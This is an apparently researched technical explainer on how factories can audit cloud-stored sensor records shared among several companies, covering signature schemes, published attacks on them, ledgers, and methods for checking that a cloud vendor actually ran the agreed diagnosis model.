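### Tags prepared in advance

In *Public auditing for real-time medical sensor data in cloud-assisted HealthIIoT system*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a scheme to speed up tagging by doing the slow part before the data exists. It is for sensors on or in patients, whose readings pass through a phone or smartwatch to the cloud. While the phone is idle, it makes tags for random placeholder numbers, using a hash with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change the data and keep the same hash by adjusting a second number. When the real block arrives, the phone calculates the adjustment that makes the block fit the finished tag. This takes one ordinary multiplication per block, compared with three slow elliptic-curve multiplications and some smaller steps during preparation.

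Ye and colleagues tested their scheme on 5,000 to 50,000 blocks of 4 kB, using a desktop workstation, not a phone. It tagged arriving data faster than two other schemes, but its preparation was slower than that of the one competing scheme that also prepares its tags. The paper shows these times only in graphs, without giving the numbers.

In *SM2-Based Offline/Online Efficient Data Integrity Verification Scheme for Multiple Application Scenarios*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2023) calculate times for a similar scheme from measurements of each operation on a PC. Preparing a tag takes about 0.72 ms, and finishing it when the data arrives takes about 0.0012 ms. Four of the five schemes they use for comparison need 2 to 11 ms per block.

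These savings depend on the device having idle time in which to prepare tags. A block in the scheme of Li and colleagues holds at most 20 bytes, so the example sensor fills 3,600 blocks a second. For each second of data, finishing the tags would take only 4 ms, but preparing them would take 2.6 seconds, so a single processor would soon run out of prepared tags. If the sensor uploads only one window an hour, the device needs just 0.44 seconds each hour to prepare the tags.

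Both designs have other drawbacks. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, the auditor must store at least 64 bytes for every 20-byte block, or about 20 GB a day for a sensor that produces 6.2 GB. Their audit also adds up the blocks without multipliers, which Ateniese and colleagues warn about. Ye and colleagues use 4 kB blocks with numbers of only 160 bits. If the phone treats each block as one large number, the calculation depends only on the block's 20-byte remainder, so the server could keep the remainder and delete the rest. Worse, a server without any data can satisfy their published audit equation by choosing one half of its answer freely and calculating the other half from public values.

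A prepared tag must also never be used for two different blocks, because anyone who saw both could calculate the secret key. An edge device restored from a backup might reuse a tag this way.

### Finding the damaged copy

A failed audit shows that something is wrong but not where. An auditor that checks many records together can split a failed batch in half, check each half, and continue until it finds the bad record. Finding one bad record among 256 takes eight rounds of splitting. In tests by Wang, Chow and colleagues, this was still faster than checking every record separately when about 18% of the answers were bad.

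Plants that keep several copies with different providers also need to know which copy to trust. *Lightweight multi-copy public data auditing scheme with error localization* (Yang, 2025) addresses this for digital twins, which are virtual models of machines that their owners update with sensor data. When an audit fails, the scheme identifies the cloud server, copy and block at fault, and the plant can restore the data without downloading any copy. Yang reports that checking takes the same amount of work however many copies and blocks there are. *Blockchain Assisted Multi-Copy Provable Data Possession With Faults Localization in Multi-Cloud Storage* addressed the same problem earlier, using a shared ledger.

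If a plant pays a provider to store three identical copies of its records, the provider can keep only one and use it to answer every audit. To prevent this, the plant has to make each copy different, for example by scrambling each with its own random numbers. A cloud model can then read only a copy that the plant has left unscrambled.

### What a plant can use today

No major cloud provider appears to sell this kind of audit as a standard service. Wang, Chow and colleagues left a full version on a commercial cloud for future work, and Ye's team and Li's team each ran their tests on a single computer. Amazon's discontinued Quantum Ledger Database was probably the closest product.

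A cloud storage service typically calculates a short value, called a checksum, for each file when it arrives, uses it to detect damage and reports it on request. Checksums protect well against faulty disks and interrupted uploads, but they offer little protection against a dishonest provider, which could delete a file and keep reporting its checksum.

A plant can make the checksum harder to fake by adding a secret. Before uploading a file, it calculates, say, 50 authentication codes for it, each with a different key, and stores the codes and keys. For each audit it sends the provider one key and asks for the matching code, which the provider cannot calculate without reading the whole file. Wang, Chow and colleagues reject this method for general use because the keys eventually run out and the file cannot change. Neither is much of a problem for a finished day of sensor readings, although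 the provider would have to agree to run the calculation.

A plant can sample its records without the provider's cooperation if the edge device signs its windows or adds authentication codes. The plant downloads 460 random windows and checks them. For one sensor this is 5.7 MB, less than a thousandth of the day's data, and the check is as likely to find a loss as an audit with special tags. The tags are worth using mainly when an outside auditor must not see the readings, or when there are thousands of records and even small downloads add up.

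Products that sign data at the source are on sale. In October 2026 the data-integrity company Tributech announced a partnership with IBM Consulting, as gHale (2026) reports in *OT Pact*. Tributech's software runs on an edge device or inside the equipment and offers proof that data is authentic from its source to the point of use. The companies also say that most operators cannot prove that the data feeding their AI models is genuine, but they have an interest in saying so, and the announcement gives no test results. Proof of origin shows whether a window is genuine when someone reads it, but the plant still has to sample its records to find out whether the cloud has kept them.

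The simplest safeguard is a second copy of the records. Raw data from one example sensor comes to 2.3 TB a year, which is a lot to store twice for hundreds of sensors. Keeping one window an hour reduces that to 108 MB, so a plant could store these windows for every machine, along with all the readings from the days around each fault. The copy should be under a different login from the cloud account, so that an intruder who can delete one can't delete the other.

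A cloud that passes every audit may still return data slowly, or in a format that only the vendor's software can read. Once a year, a plant could download a full day of data from one sensor, which takes about eight minutes on a 100-megabit line. It could then check the signatures and see whether its own staff can still open the file and find the shaft speed.

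## How can several companies audit records that they share?

Several companies often write to one machine's record. Suppose a plant runs a press, a machine builder supports it remotely and a maintenance firm repairs it. The plant's edge device uploads the example sensor's readings, the builder changes alarm thresholds and machine details, and the maintenance firm adds a note after each repair.

In March the firm replaces the drive-end bearing. In June the new bearing fails, and the note in the cloud lists a bearing type that the builder never approved. A storage audit can show that the stored note has not changed since someone tagged it. The companies also need to know which of them wrote that version, and when.

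### Whose tag covers a block?

The audit described earlier uses tags made with one secret number. If the three companies share that number, any of them can tag any block, so a tag does not show who wrote the block. When one company leaves, the others have to choose a new number and tag every block again.

If each company has its own secret, the auditor can sort the sampled blocks by writer and check one combined answer S against three public keys:

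e(S, g) = e(A₁, K₁) · e(A₂, K₂) · e(A₃, K₃)

Here A₁ is the value A from the earlier audit, calculated only over the plant's blocks, and A₂ and A₃ are the corresponding values for the builder's and the firm's blocks. The auditor must compute one more pairing for each extra writer. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *An Improved Blockchain-Based Cloud Auditing Scheme Using Dynamic Aggregate Signatures* that a pairing takes 32.7 ms, so two more writers add about 65 ms.

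The drawback is that the auditor learns who wrote each block. Even without reading the blocks, an insurer that audits the record could see that the maintenance firm wrote 40 of them one night and guess that the press broke down.

Correcting a block under its old number creates a different risk, because it lets the cloud alter everything a company has written. Suppose the company tags a block containing 5 and later corrects it to 8 under the same block number i. The cloud now has the tags (H(i) · u^5)^x and (H(i) · u^8)^x. Dividing the second by the first gives u^(3x), from which the cloud can calculate u^(dx) for any number d. If the cloud adds d to any other block from that company, it can multiply the block's tag by u^(dx) to make the tag valid again. To prevent this, each corrected version needs a new block number, and the record should keep the old version beside it.

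### Hiding the writer with ring signatures

Wang, Li and Li designed *Oruta* (2012) to hide the writer's identity from the auditor. It uses ring signatures, which prove that one member of a group signed something without showing which one.

For example, suppose the secrets of the plant, the builder and the firm are 2, 3 and 5, and a block's number and content together give the value 31. A valid tag is any three numbers a, b and c for which 2a + 3b + 5c = 31. If the firm writes the block, it picks a = 4 and b = 1 at random and solves for c, which is 4. If the builder had written it, it might have picked a = 1 and c = 1 and solved for b, which is 8. Neither tag shows which number the writer calculated.

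In the real scheme these numbers are exponents, which nobody can read from the tag. The firm calculates what the other companies' parts contribute from their public keys, then uses its own secret to solve for the last part, so an outsider with no secret cannot finish a tag. To audit many blocks, the cloud combines the tags part by part into S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the auditor checks that e(S₁, K₁) · e(S₂, K₂) · e(S₃, K₃) = e(A, g).

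Each tag needs one part per member, so tags grow with the group. Oruta limits this overhead by covering many numbers with one tag. The figures in the table are for blocks of 100 numbers of 32 bytes each, with the element sizes and pairing time that Lei and colleagues use.

| Members | Tag for a 3,200-byte block | Extra storage per sensor per day | Pairings in one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 bytes | 373 MB (6%) | 4, or 0.13 s |
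| 10 | 640 bytes | 1.2 GB (20%) | 11, or 0.36 s |
| 100 | 6,400 bytes | 12.4 GB (200%) | 101, or 3.3 s |

This is practical for three companies. If a machine builder put a hundred customers into one group, however, the tags would take up twice as much storage as the readings. Changing the membership also takes a lot of work, because a new member adds a part to every tag and the companies have to make all the tags again.

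The larger problem for the press is that ring signatures do not hide the writer well enough from the auditor, yet they prevent the companies from tracing changes. The auditor can guess who wrote a block correctly one time in three, and more often by noticing that only an edge device writes six blocks a second all night. The plant cannot find out whether the builder or the maintenance firm changed the bearing note, because the tag also hides the writer from the other members.

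The careless correction is also worse with ring signatures, because one company's mistake would expose the records of all three. The cloud can divide the two tags part by part to get a tag for the difference that works on any block, whoever wrote it.

### Tracing a wrong entry

In a group signature scheme, a manager gives each member a signing key, and anyone can check a signature against a single public key for the whole group. Only the manager can "open" a signature to identify the writer, who stays anonymous to outsiders. Signatures stay the same size however many members join. *Knox*, another scheme by Wang, Li and Li, uses group signatures to audit records shared by large groups.

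The companies then have to agree on a manager. The plant seems the natural choice because it owns the press, but in a warranty dispute it would be both a party and the only company able to identify who wrote an entry. If the manager also generates the members' keys, it can sign as any of them and blame them for an entry they never made. *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Multiple Managers Shared Data in the Cloud* criticises earlier schemes for assuming a single manager and ignoring this risk. The press could have three managers, any two of whom could together identify the signer of an entry.

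Some ring signatures allow tracing without a manager. Fujisaki and Suzuki, in *Traceable Ring Signature*, restrict anonymity because, they argue, full anonymity protects malicious or irresponsible signers. In their scheme, a member who signs two different statements on the same issue reveals its identity. This would expose a firm that filed two conflicting notes about one repair, but not a firm that filed a single false one. Lin and Wang, in *Repudiable Ring Signature*, study signatures that let every member who did not sign prove it. If the plant and the builder both prove that they did not write the bearing note, only the maintenance firm could have written it. However, the method depends on the companies' cooperation, and a company that has lost its old key or gone out of business can no longer clear itself.

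Most machine records don't need any of this, since the three companies usually want to see each other's names and hide them only from the auditor. Each company can put an ordinary digital signature inside its entry. The plant then makes the audit tags for all blocks with its own key, so the auditor sees one writer, and the masking described earlier hides the content. But every entry must pass through the plant, which could delay or drop it, so the builder and the firm should get a signed receipt for each one.

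*Identity-preserving public auditing for shared cloud data* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme that achieves a similar result without sending entries through one company. During an audit, the scheme converts the different members' tags into tags of the member who requested it. The number of pairings does not grow with the number of blocks or members.

### When a company leaves

Suppose the plant replaces its maintenance firm. The old firm's tags are still mathematically valid, but the firm can also still use its key to make new ones. With help from someone at the cloud provider, it could rewrite its March note and tag it again.

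The remaining companies could download the old entries and tag them again. Tagging a thousand 2 kB notes would take less than four minutes on the workstation that Wang, Chow and colleagues used in their tests. But if the firm that left also ran the edge device that tagged the readings, retagging a year of data from one sensor would take the same workstation four to eight years.

In Wang, Li and Li's *Panda* (2013), the cloud converts the old tags, so nobody has to download anything. If the old secret is 3 and the new one is 12, the cloud receives only the ratio, 4, and raises each old tag to that power. This turns a tag made with 3 into one made with 12 without revealing either secret to the cloud. Lei and colleagues allow 3.3 ms for raising an element to a power. At that speed, one processor core could convert a day of the sensor's 4 kB blocks in about 84 minutes, or a year of them in three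 weeks.

But the old firm knows its secret was 3. If it tells the cloud, the cloud can multiply 3 by 4 to get the new secret. If the plant had used its own key for the conversion, the cloud could also forge any of the plant's entries.

Cryptographers have tried to remove this weakness. *A lightweight auditing service for shared data with secure user revocation* (Rabaninejad, 2022) uses a new re-signing method designed to keep a cloud and a former member from learning anything about anyone else's key. It also hides the writers' identities and requires little computation from members when they write. The same researchers posted an earlier design with the same two aims, *CoRPA*, in 2017 and withdrew it five months later. The scheme of He and colleagues avoids re-signing.

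A plant can also limit the damage by creating a caretaker key that it uses only for the old firm's entries. A cloud that learned this key could forge only the entries that the old firm could already have forged. To prevent those forgeries, all three companies can store the root of the record's hash tree on the day the firm leaves, as they would to guard against a stolen signing key.

### Attacks on audits of shared records

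The security claims of several of these schemes did not hold, and Oruta has failed at least twice. *On the security of auditing mechanisms for secure cloud storage* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2014) showed that an active attacker, who interferes with the system instead of only listening, could alter the data in Oruta, Knox and a third scheme without the auditor noticing.

Audits that add up blocks are open to this kind of interference if nobody protects the answer on its way to the auditor. In the earlier example, changing the 8 to a 9 raised an honest cloud's answer from 34 to 37. But the attacker knows the multiplier and the size of the change, so it can intercept the answer and subtract 3. The auditor then receives 34 and accepts the records as intact. If the cloud signs its answers, the auditor will notice the altered answer.

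*Security enhancement of an auditing scheme for shared cloud data* (Rabaninejad, Attari and colleagues, 2022) describes two attacks on Oruta and shows that a dishonest server could change the stored data at will without being caught. This is more serious than an attack by an outsider because the audit is meant to check the server, and signing the server's answers does not stop it from lying. Rabaninejad and colleagues also give a repair, which they say keeps all of Oruta's features with minimal extra overhead.

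Panda had two faults. Ma, Li and colleagues (2015), in *On the Security of a Public Auditing Protocol for Shared Data*, found that in its first version the auditor could not tell which public key to use for a converted tag, which caused problems even in honest audits. *Comments on a Public Auditing Mechanism for Shared Cloud Data Service* (2014) showed that a server that had lost a block could answer with another block and its signature, so an auditor who sampled 460 blocks would not detect the loss.

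| Scheme | Who could cheat | What the audit missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oruta, Knox | An active attacker | Altered data | Yu and colleagues |
| Oruta | The cloud | Altered data | Rabaninejad and colleagues |
| Panda | The cloud | Lost blocks | *Comments on a Public Auditing Mechanism for Shared Cloud Data Service* |
| A group scheme by Shen and colleagues | The cloud | Deletion of all the data | *New group user based privacy preserving cloud auditing protocol* |
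| A ledger scheme by Li, Wu and colleagues | The cloud | Deleted blocks | Lei and colleagues |

Each of these critics also proposed a repair, usually with a new proof.

### Who should audit?

All three companies have an interest in the audit's result. The plant might report a failed audit to void a contract, and the builder might overlook one that would support a warranty claim. An outside auditor is more neutral but still works for whoever pays for the audit.

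The companies don't need to trust the auditor's arithmetic, because anyone with the public keys can repeat the final check. The auditor can publish its questions and the cloud's short answers, and the other companies can recalculate the result in about a second. They still have to trust the auditor to pick blocks at random. Lei and colleagues describe how a corrupt member could collude with the cloud and ask only about blocks that are still intact.

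The companies can prevent this by choosing the blocks together. Each one picks a secret random number and sends the others its hash. Once all the hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed that determines which blocks the audit checks. If even one company chose its number honestly, the others cannot control the result. A company can still refuse to reveal its number after seeing the rest, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed audit.

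### A ledger in place of the auditor

A ledger, often called a blockchain, is a list of entries that several computers copy and extend together. Each group of entries contains the hash of the previous group, so no single company can change earlier entries without the others noticing. For the press, each company would run one of the computers. The ledger can hold the block hashes, the audit questions and answers, and a program that picks the auditor.

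A ledger is poorly suited to storing the readings themselves, and even their hashes take up space. One 32-byte hash for each 4 kB block comes to 49 MB a day for the example sensor, and every member stores a copy. A hundred sensors would add about 1,760 hashes a second. *Hyperledger Fabric* (Androulaki and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 3,500 transactions a second on a ledger for known members, so if each hash were a separate transaction, these sensors would use about half of that capacity. If each sensor adds one root a day instead, a hundred sensors need 3.2 kB a day.

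The delay in the Hyperledger Fabric tests was under a second. Bitcoin, which Lei and colleagues cite as proof that ledgers are secure, adds a group of entries only about every ten minutes. A diagnosis need not wait for either ledger, but the delay matters when someone has to prove that an entry existed before a failure. A ledger cannot show which of two events came first if they were closer together than its recording delay.

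Three companies are also usually too few to keep a ledger consistent if one of them lies, because protocols for this generally need at least four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two. Hyperledger Fabric's tests used an ordering service that could survive computer crashes but not dishonest members. The owners of the press could invite the insurer to become the fourth member.

### How a cloud could pass without the data

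Lei and colleagues examined a ledger scheme that Li, Wu and colleagues published in 2020. The data owner encrypts each block, hashes the result, and puts the hashes on the ledger. The cloud receives the encrypted blocks and the hashes. In an audit, the cloud returns the root of the hash tree, another ledger member calculates the root from the hashes on the ledger, and the owner compares the two.

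The roots match as long as the cloud has the hashes, so it can delete blocks and still pass the audit. With one block per window, it could replace a day of the example sensor's readings, 6.2 GB, with 16 MB of hashes. It could even keep nothing and read the hashes from the ledger during an audit. The ledger works correctly in each case, since nobody alters a hash. The flaw is in the audit, which the cloud can pass without reading the data.

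The scheme also had an algebraic check, much like the audit in the previous section, but its formula required the cloud to add up the unencrypted blocks. The cloud had only the encrypted blocks, so even an honest cloud could not have answered. Lei and colleagues changed the formula to use the encrypted blocks.

They also describe an attack in which the cloud reuses an old answer. If the first audit's multipliers are 2 and 3 and the next audit's are 4 and 6, the cloud can double its old answer from 34 to 68 and adjust the tags to match. The attack works only if every new multiplier is the same multiple of the old one. An auditor that picks 460 fresh multipliers at random will practically never produce such a set.

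To stop the attack anyway, Lei and colleagues added a random number from the cloud. For each audit the cloud picks a secret β, sends Y = g^β, and mixes β into its answer S. The auditor checks

e(S, g) = e(A · Y^h, K)

where h is the sum of the hashes of the sampled blocks. Lei and colleagues prove that forging an answer would be as hard as a standard problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve.

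But a cloud can easily forge one, because it chooses Y after it has seen the question. It makes up a sum M, calculates A from M and the public values, picks any number t, and sets Y = (g^t / A)^(1/h), so that A · Y^h equals g^t. The answer S = K^t passes, since e(K^t, g) = e(g^t, K). The cloud has used no data except the blocks' hashes, so it can again delete the readings and keep 32 bytes per block. A cheating cloud doesn't know β, but the published check doesn't require it to show that it does. The proof doesn't cover this attack because it assumes Y is given. Without the random number, the equation would be the ordinary audit from the previous section, which doesn't have this flaw.

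Lei and colleagues also overstate the computing time their audits need. They use 460 checks to detect a loss of 10% of the blocks with 99% certainty, but by their own formula about 44 are enough, and 460 are needed only for a loss of 1%. By their timings, using 44 checks would cut the cloud's part of an audit from 3.1 seconds to 0.3 and the auditor's from 3.2 to 0.4.

A plant should therefore read a security proof as carefully as a contract, because the proof covers only a stated attacker who follows stated rules. The attacks above exploited what those rules left out, such as who picks a number, who names the blocks, or whether the cloud needs the data at all. Deleting a block to test the software does not help much, because the honest program will fail the audit as it should, whereas a dishonest cloud would run a different program designed to pass. A plant should hire a cryptographer to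 try to write such a program before relying on a scheme. Older designs that many people have tried to break, such as that of Shacham and Waters, are safer than a recent variant with extra features.

### Ledgers on the shop floor

The evidence for these schemes comes from calculations and simulations. For their scheme, He and colleagues calculated and simulated the overhead. Lei and colleagues estimated theirs by multiplying published times for single operations by the number of operations. They did not run a ledger or a cloud, and they leave tests in real cloud environments for later. They propose their scheme for hospitals and for drone swarms, where flight data resembles a sensor's stream, but report no trial in either setting.

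Judging by their own figures, it would probably not keep up with a vibration sensor. Preparing a block takes 6.7 ms. If each block is a single 32-byte number, the size their 256-bit group allows, the example sensor fills 2,250 blocks a second, and preparing them would take about 15 processor cores. It could easily handle maintenance notes and threshold changes, which amount to a few kilobytes a day.

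Ledgers shared between companies have also failed for commercial reasons. Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, a ledger for shipping documents, in 2023 because it did not get the industry-wide cooperation it needed. Sharing one press's records is easier when the three companies involved already have contracts with each other, but a machine builder may not want to join a different ledger for each customer.

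For most plants, signed entries and a shared root will do the same job with tools that already exist. Each company signs what it writes. At the end of each day, every company calculates the root of that day's hash tree from the entries, signs it and sends it to the other two. The root and three elliptic-curve signatures take 224 bytes, or 7.3 kB with ML-DSA signatures. The companies can later use the root from March to check whether anyone has changed the maintenance firm's note since.

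This arrangement has no protocol for settling disagreements, so the contract must include one. A company that refuses to sign a day's root should have to name the entry it objects to within, say, two working days, while the technicians still remember what they did and the edge device still has the readings.

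## How can a plant check that the cloud ran the agreed diagnosis?

A storage audit can show that a cloud still holds every window a plant uploaded, but not that it ran a model on them. The vendor might run a smaller or older model, skip some windows, or return an old answer. Most machines are healthy most of the time, so a program that always answers "normal" would usually be right, and the plant would notice only when a bearing failed.

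A vendor can save money by skipping work. If the model takes 5 ms per window, as assumed in the latency budget, one example sensor keeps a processor busy for 42 minutes a day, and ten thousand sensors need about 290 processors. A vendor can also deviate from the agreed diagnosis by accident, for instance if one server still runs last year's model after an update.

Most of the evidence on such deviations comes from language models, which many companies host for paying users. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a dishonest host could substitute a smaller model or a version with less precise weights. The host could do this for only some requests, or recognise known test questions and send only those to the real model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe two real cases. Some hosts of the Kimi K2 model matched a reference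 version only 61% to 72% of the time on one measure of behaviour, and a bug in Anthropic's own service went undetected for weeks.

A plant can check for such deviations only if the contract defines the model. The vendor can give the plant a hash of the model's program and weights, and a new hash with each update. Each answer should carry the model's version, the window's hash and counter, and the vendor's signature.

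### Repeating a random share of the work

The simplest check is to have someone else rerun the agreed model on a few windows and compare the answers. As in a storage audit, the chance of finding a problem is 1 − (1 − c)^n, but here c is the share of windows that did not go through the agreed model and n is the number of windows rerun.

If the cloud did not process 5% of the windows as agreed, repeating the diagnosis on 90 windows reveals it 99% of the time, because the chance of missing it is 0.95^90, or 0.0099. For the example sensor, 90 windows contain 15 seconds of readings (1.1 MB), and repeating them takes under half a second of computing.

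The formula assumes that the cloud cannot predict which windows the plant will check, so the plant should choose them only after it has the signed answers. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies the same rule to language models by having the host commit to its intermediate results before a random function picks the positions to repeat.

The formula also assumes that skipping a window visibly changes the answer. If the plant compares only the labels, a cloud that answers "normal" without running anything will pass every check on a healthy machine. The plant should also ask for the probability the model gives to each possible state, which the cloud can hardly guess to several decimal places without running the model. Ten probabilities of four bytes each add 20 MB a day per sensor.

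Without exact scores, checking takes more work and is less reliable. *API-TAIL* (2026) judges language models by their text alone. With 200 requests, it detected a substitution of 10% at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. With exact scores, 44 repeats would be enough to detect it 99% of the time.

Repeating the diagnosis on randomly chosen windows would probably miss a single falsified minute, as a storage audit would. Ninety repeats would include a window from that minute only 6% of the time. But after a breakdown, the plant knows which minutes matter and can ask for the diagnosis to be repeated for all of them, if someone has kept the model version used at the time.

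The main obstacle is that the vendor seldom wants to give the plant its model. The vendor could instead deposit a copy with a test laboratory that both sides trust. If an edge device in the plant already runs the model, as in the design by Dong and colleagues, the plant can compare that device's scores with the cloud's. Two competing clouds could also run the same model, with a referee stepping in only when their results differ.

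### When honest computers disagree

Two computers can both run the agreed model correctly on the same window and still get slightly different scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit numbers, the sum (65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001). The correct answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 chip returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0, presumably because the small products were lost to rounding when the chip added them to the large ones.

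Software adds further differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA chips usually round the inputs of nominally 32-bit matrix multiplications to about three significant digits, unless the programmer turns this off.

To make the results match, *EigenAI* (2026) requires every computer to use the same chip design. *Verde* (2025) rewrites common operations so that they add numbers in a fixed order on any hardware. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round numbers, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. With their method, the checker only has to know which chip the cloud used.

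The checker can also accept small differences in results. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran four models, including an image classifier, on four kinds of graphics chip and recorded how far the results of each operation differed. They set limits from these measurements, which for language models were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case that the rules of arithmetic allow. Every attack they tried exceeded the limits, and no honest result did. When two parties disagree, the method narrows the dispute down to a single operation, but a diagnosis model takes only milliseconds, so a referee can repeat the whole run instead.

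The limits should cover only the computers the vendor uses. Karvonen and colleagues found that allowing for two kinds of chip made the smallest deviation they tested harder to detect. A diagnosis model can avoid the problem by using whole numbers, as versions for microcontrollers often do, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order.

### Planting windows with known faults

A plant that has no one to rerun the diagnosis can mix recordings of past faults into its uploads. If the cloud returns "normal" for one of them, either it skipped that recording or the model missed the fault. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, where the user hides marker words at random positions in a prompt.

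The planted windows must look like ordinary ones. A platform that searches for identical hashes to catch replays would detect an exact copy of an old window. The plant can avoid this by starting each window a few readings later in the old recording, which changes all the hashes. A single faulty window among thousands of healthy ones would also look odd, because a bearing fault lasts longer than a sixth of a second. The plant should therefore insert several minutes of faulty data at a time. Public recordings such as the Case Western set are unsuitable because any vendor could recognise them.

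Planting also puts false readings into the plant's own signed record. The plant can list the planted windows beforehand, give the vendor a hash of the list, and reveal the list after the test. The hash proves that the plant did not make up the list later, and the revealed list lets the vendor remove the windows from its training data.

Even a correctly run model misses some faults, which limits what the test can show. Dong and colleagues' model found 77.6% of faulty samples, so it would find about 78 of 100 planted windows, give or take eight. A cloud that skipped 5% of windows would find about 74, which is too close to 78 to distinguish. A cloud that skipped half would find about 39. The test becomes much more sensitive if a laboratory with a copy of the model calculates the correct scores in advance, because each planted window then works like a repeat.

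### Attestation, from measurement to data key

Repeats and planted windows find cheating afterwards. A trusted execution environment aims to prevent it by running the model in a protected area of the processor, and attestation lets the plant check what is running there before it sends any readings. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, describe a typical sequence, which would work like this for a diagnosis:

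1. The plant and the vendor agree on the software and record its measurement, which is a hash of everything the computer should load.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes what it actually loads.
3. The software inside creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one there.
4. The plant sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the new public key. The chip maker's certificates show that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
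6. The plant checks the signature, the measurement and the random number. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
7. Only then does the plant encrypt its data key with the environment's public key and send it. The software inside decrypts the windows, runs the model and signs the answers.

If the model runs on a graphics chip, that chip needs its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the processor and the graphics chip encrypt the link between them, and the graphics chip releases its keys only after both reports pass.

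The measurement must cover the diagnosis program and the model's weights. Thijsman and colleagues warn that basic reports cover only the hardware and its firmware, and that cloud customers often cannot see which code runs on top. If the weights load after the measurement, the measured program should check that their hash matches the agreed one.

Even a perfect report does not cover individual windows, and the cloud can still withhold some of them. The plant can detect these gaps from the counters in the signed answers. The arrangement also suits a vendor that wants to keep its model secret, since the cloud provider cannot read the weights and the plant receives only answers.

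### How much protection slows the model

The best available comparison for a diagnosis model is a small image classifier that Thijsman and colleagues ran 5,000 times on an AMD processor. Protection raised the total time by 20%, from 2.40 to 2.89 seconds. This added 0.1 ms per image, compared with the example sensor's ordinary delay of 219 ms. An attestation report took about 4.4 ms, and the plant needs one only when it connects.

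Results for larger models are mixed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models on Intel processors with less than 10% loss of throughput and up to 20% more delay. On NVIDIA's H100 graphics chip, they lost 4% to 8% of throughput. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that requests took 21% to 27% longer on the H100.

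Configuration explains part of the spread. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, lost 1% to 3% of performance on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They traced much of the loss to an extra 12 microseconds each time the processor launches a calculation on the graphics chip. For a small network with 20 separate launches, this adds about 0.24 milliseconds, which could be a large percentage of a very short run but would hardly delay a diagnosis. Running such a small model on an ordinary processor is also simpler.

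### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker with physical access to the server places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers extracted secret keys even from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. These included keys that sign attestation reports. With these keys, an attacker could also defeat NVIDIA's protection and run models with no protected environment.

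SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that the company's technology is not meant to stop physical attacks.

Other attacks need only software, usually with control of the host computer, which the cloud's operator has. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. CacheWarp defeated AMD's integrity protection in 2023, and two attacks targeted Intel's technology in 2024. In February 2025, Google found a flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions, on AMD machines. Chip makers generally respond to software attacks with updates. Attestation reports show the firmware version, so a plant can refuse to send its key to a machine without the latest updates.

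The risk from these attacks depends on who owns the server. A vendor that rents computers from a large cloud provider cannot physically open them, so it would need the provider's help or a software flaw, but a machine builder with its own servers can open them. Any vendor could buy one server, extract its signing key and use it to produce false reports from elsewhere. If the cloud provider confirms which chips are in its data centers, the plant can reject reports from any other chip.

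### Proving the answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor show that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular window of readings, without revealing the model's weights. The plant can check the proof without trusting the vendor or the chip maker. Homomorphic encryption hides the readings from the cloud, but does not by itself prove that the cloud ran the agreed diagnosis.

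The vendor first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights. It then has to prove that its calculations were correct. Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums of products, which many proof systems check with a method called sumcheck.

In a small example, a vendor claims that the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. The formula h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy gives these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

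1. The vendor adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives the line 5 + 8x. The plant checks the line at x = 0 and x = 1, where it gives 5 and 13, and 5 + 13 = 18.
2. The plant picks a random number, say x = 3, where the line gives 29. The vendor now has to show that h(3, 0) and h(3, 1) add up to 29. It sends the line 7 + 15y, and the plant checks that 7 + 22 = 29.
3. The plant picks another random number, say y = 5, where the second line gives 82. It then needs one value of the formula, h(3, 5) = 1 + 6 + 15 + 60 = 82, which matches.

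A vendor that claimed 19 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 5 + 9x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so evaluating them at a random number from an enormous range almost certainly leaves the vendor with another false claim. In the last step the vendor has to give a false value at a single point, which the plant detects by checking the commitment. The method saves the plant work because the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

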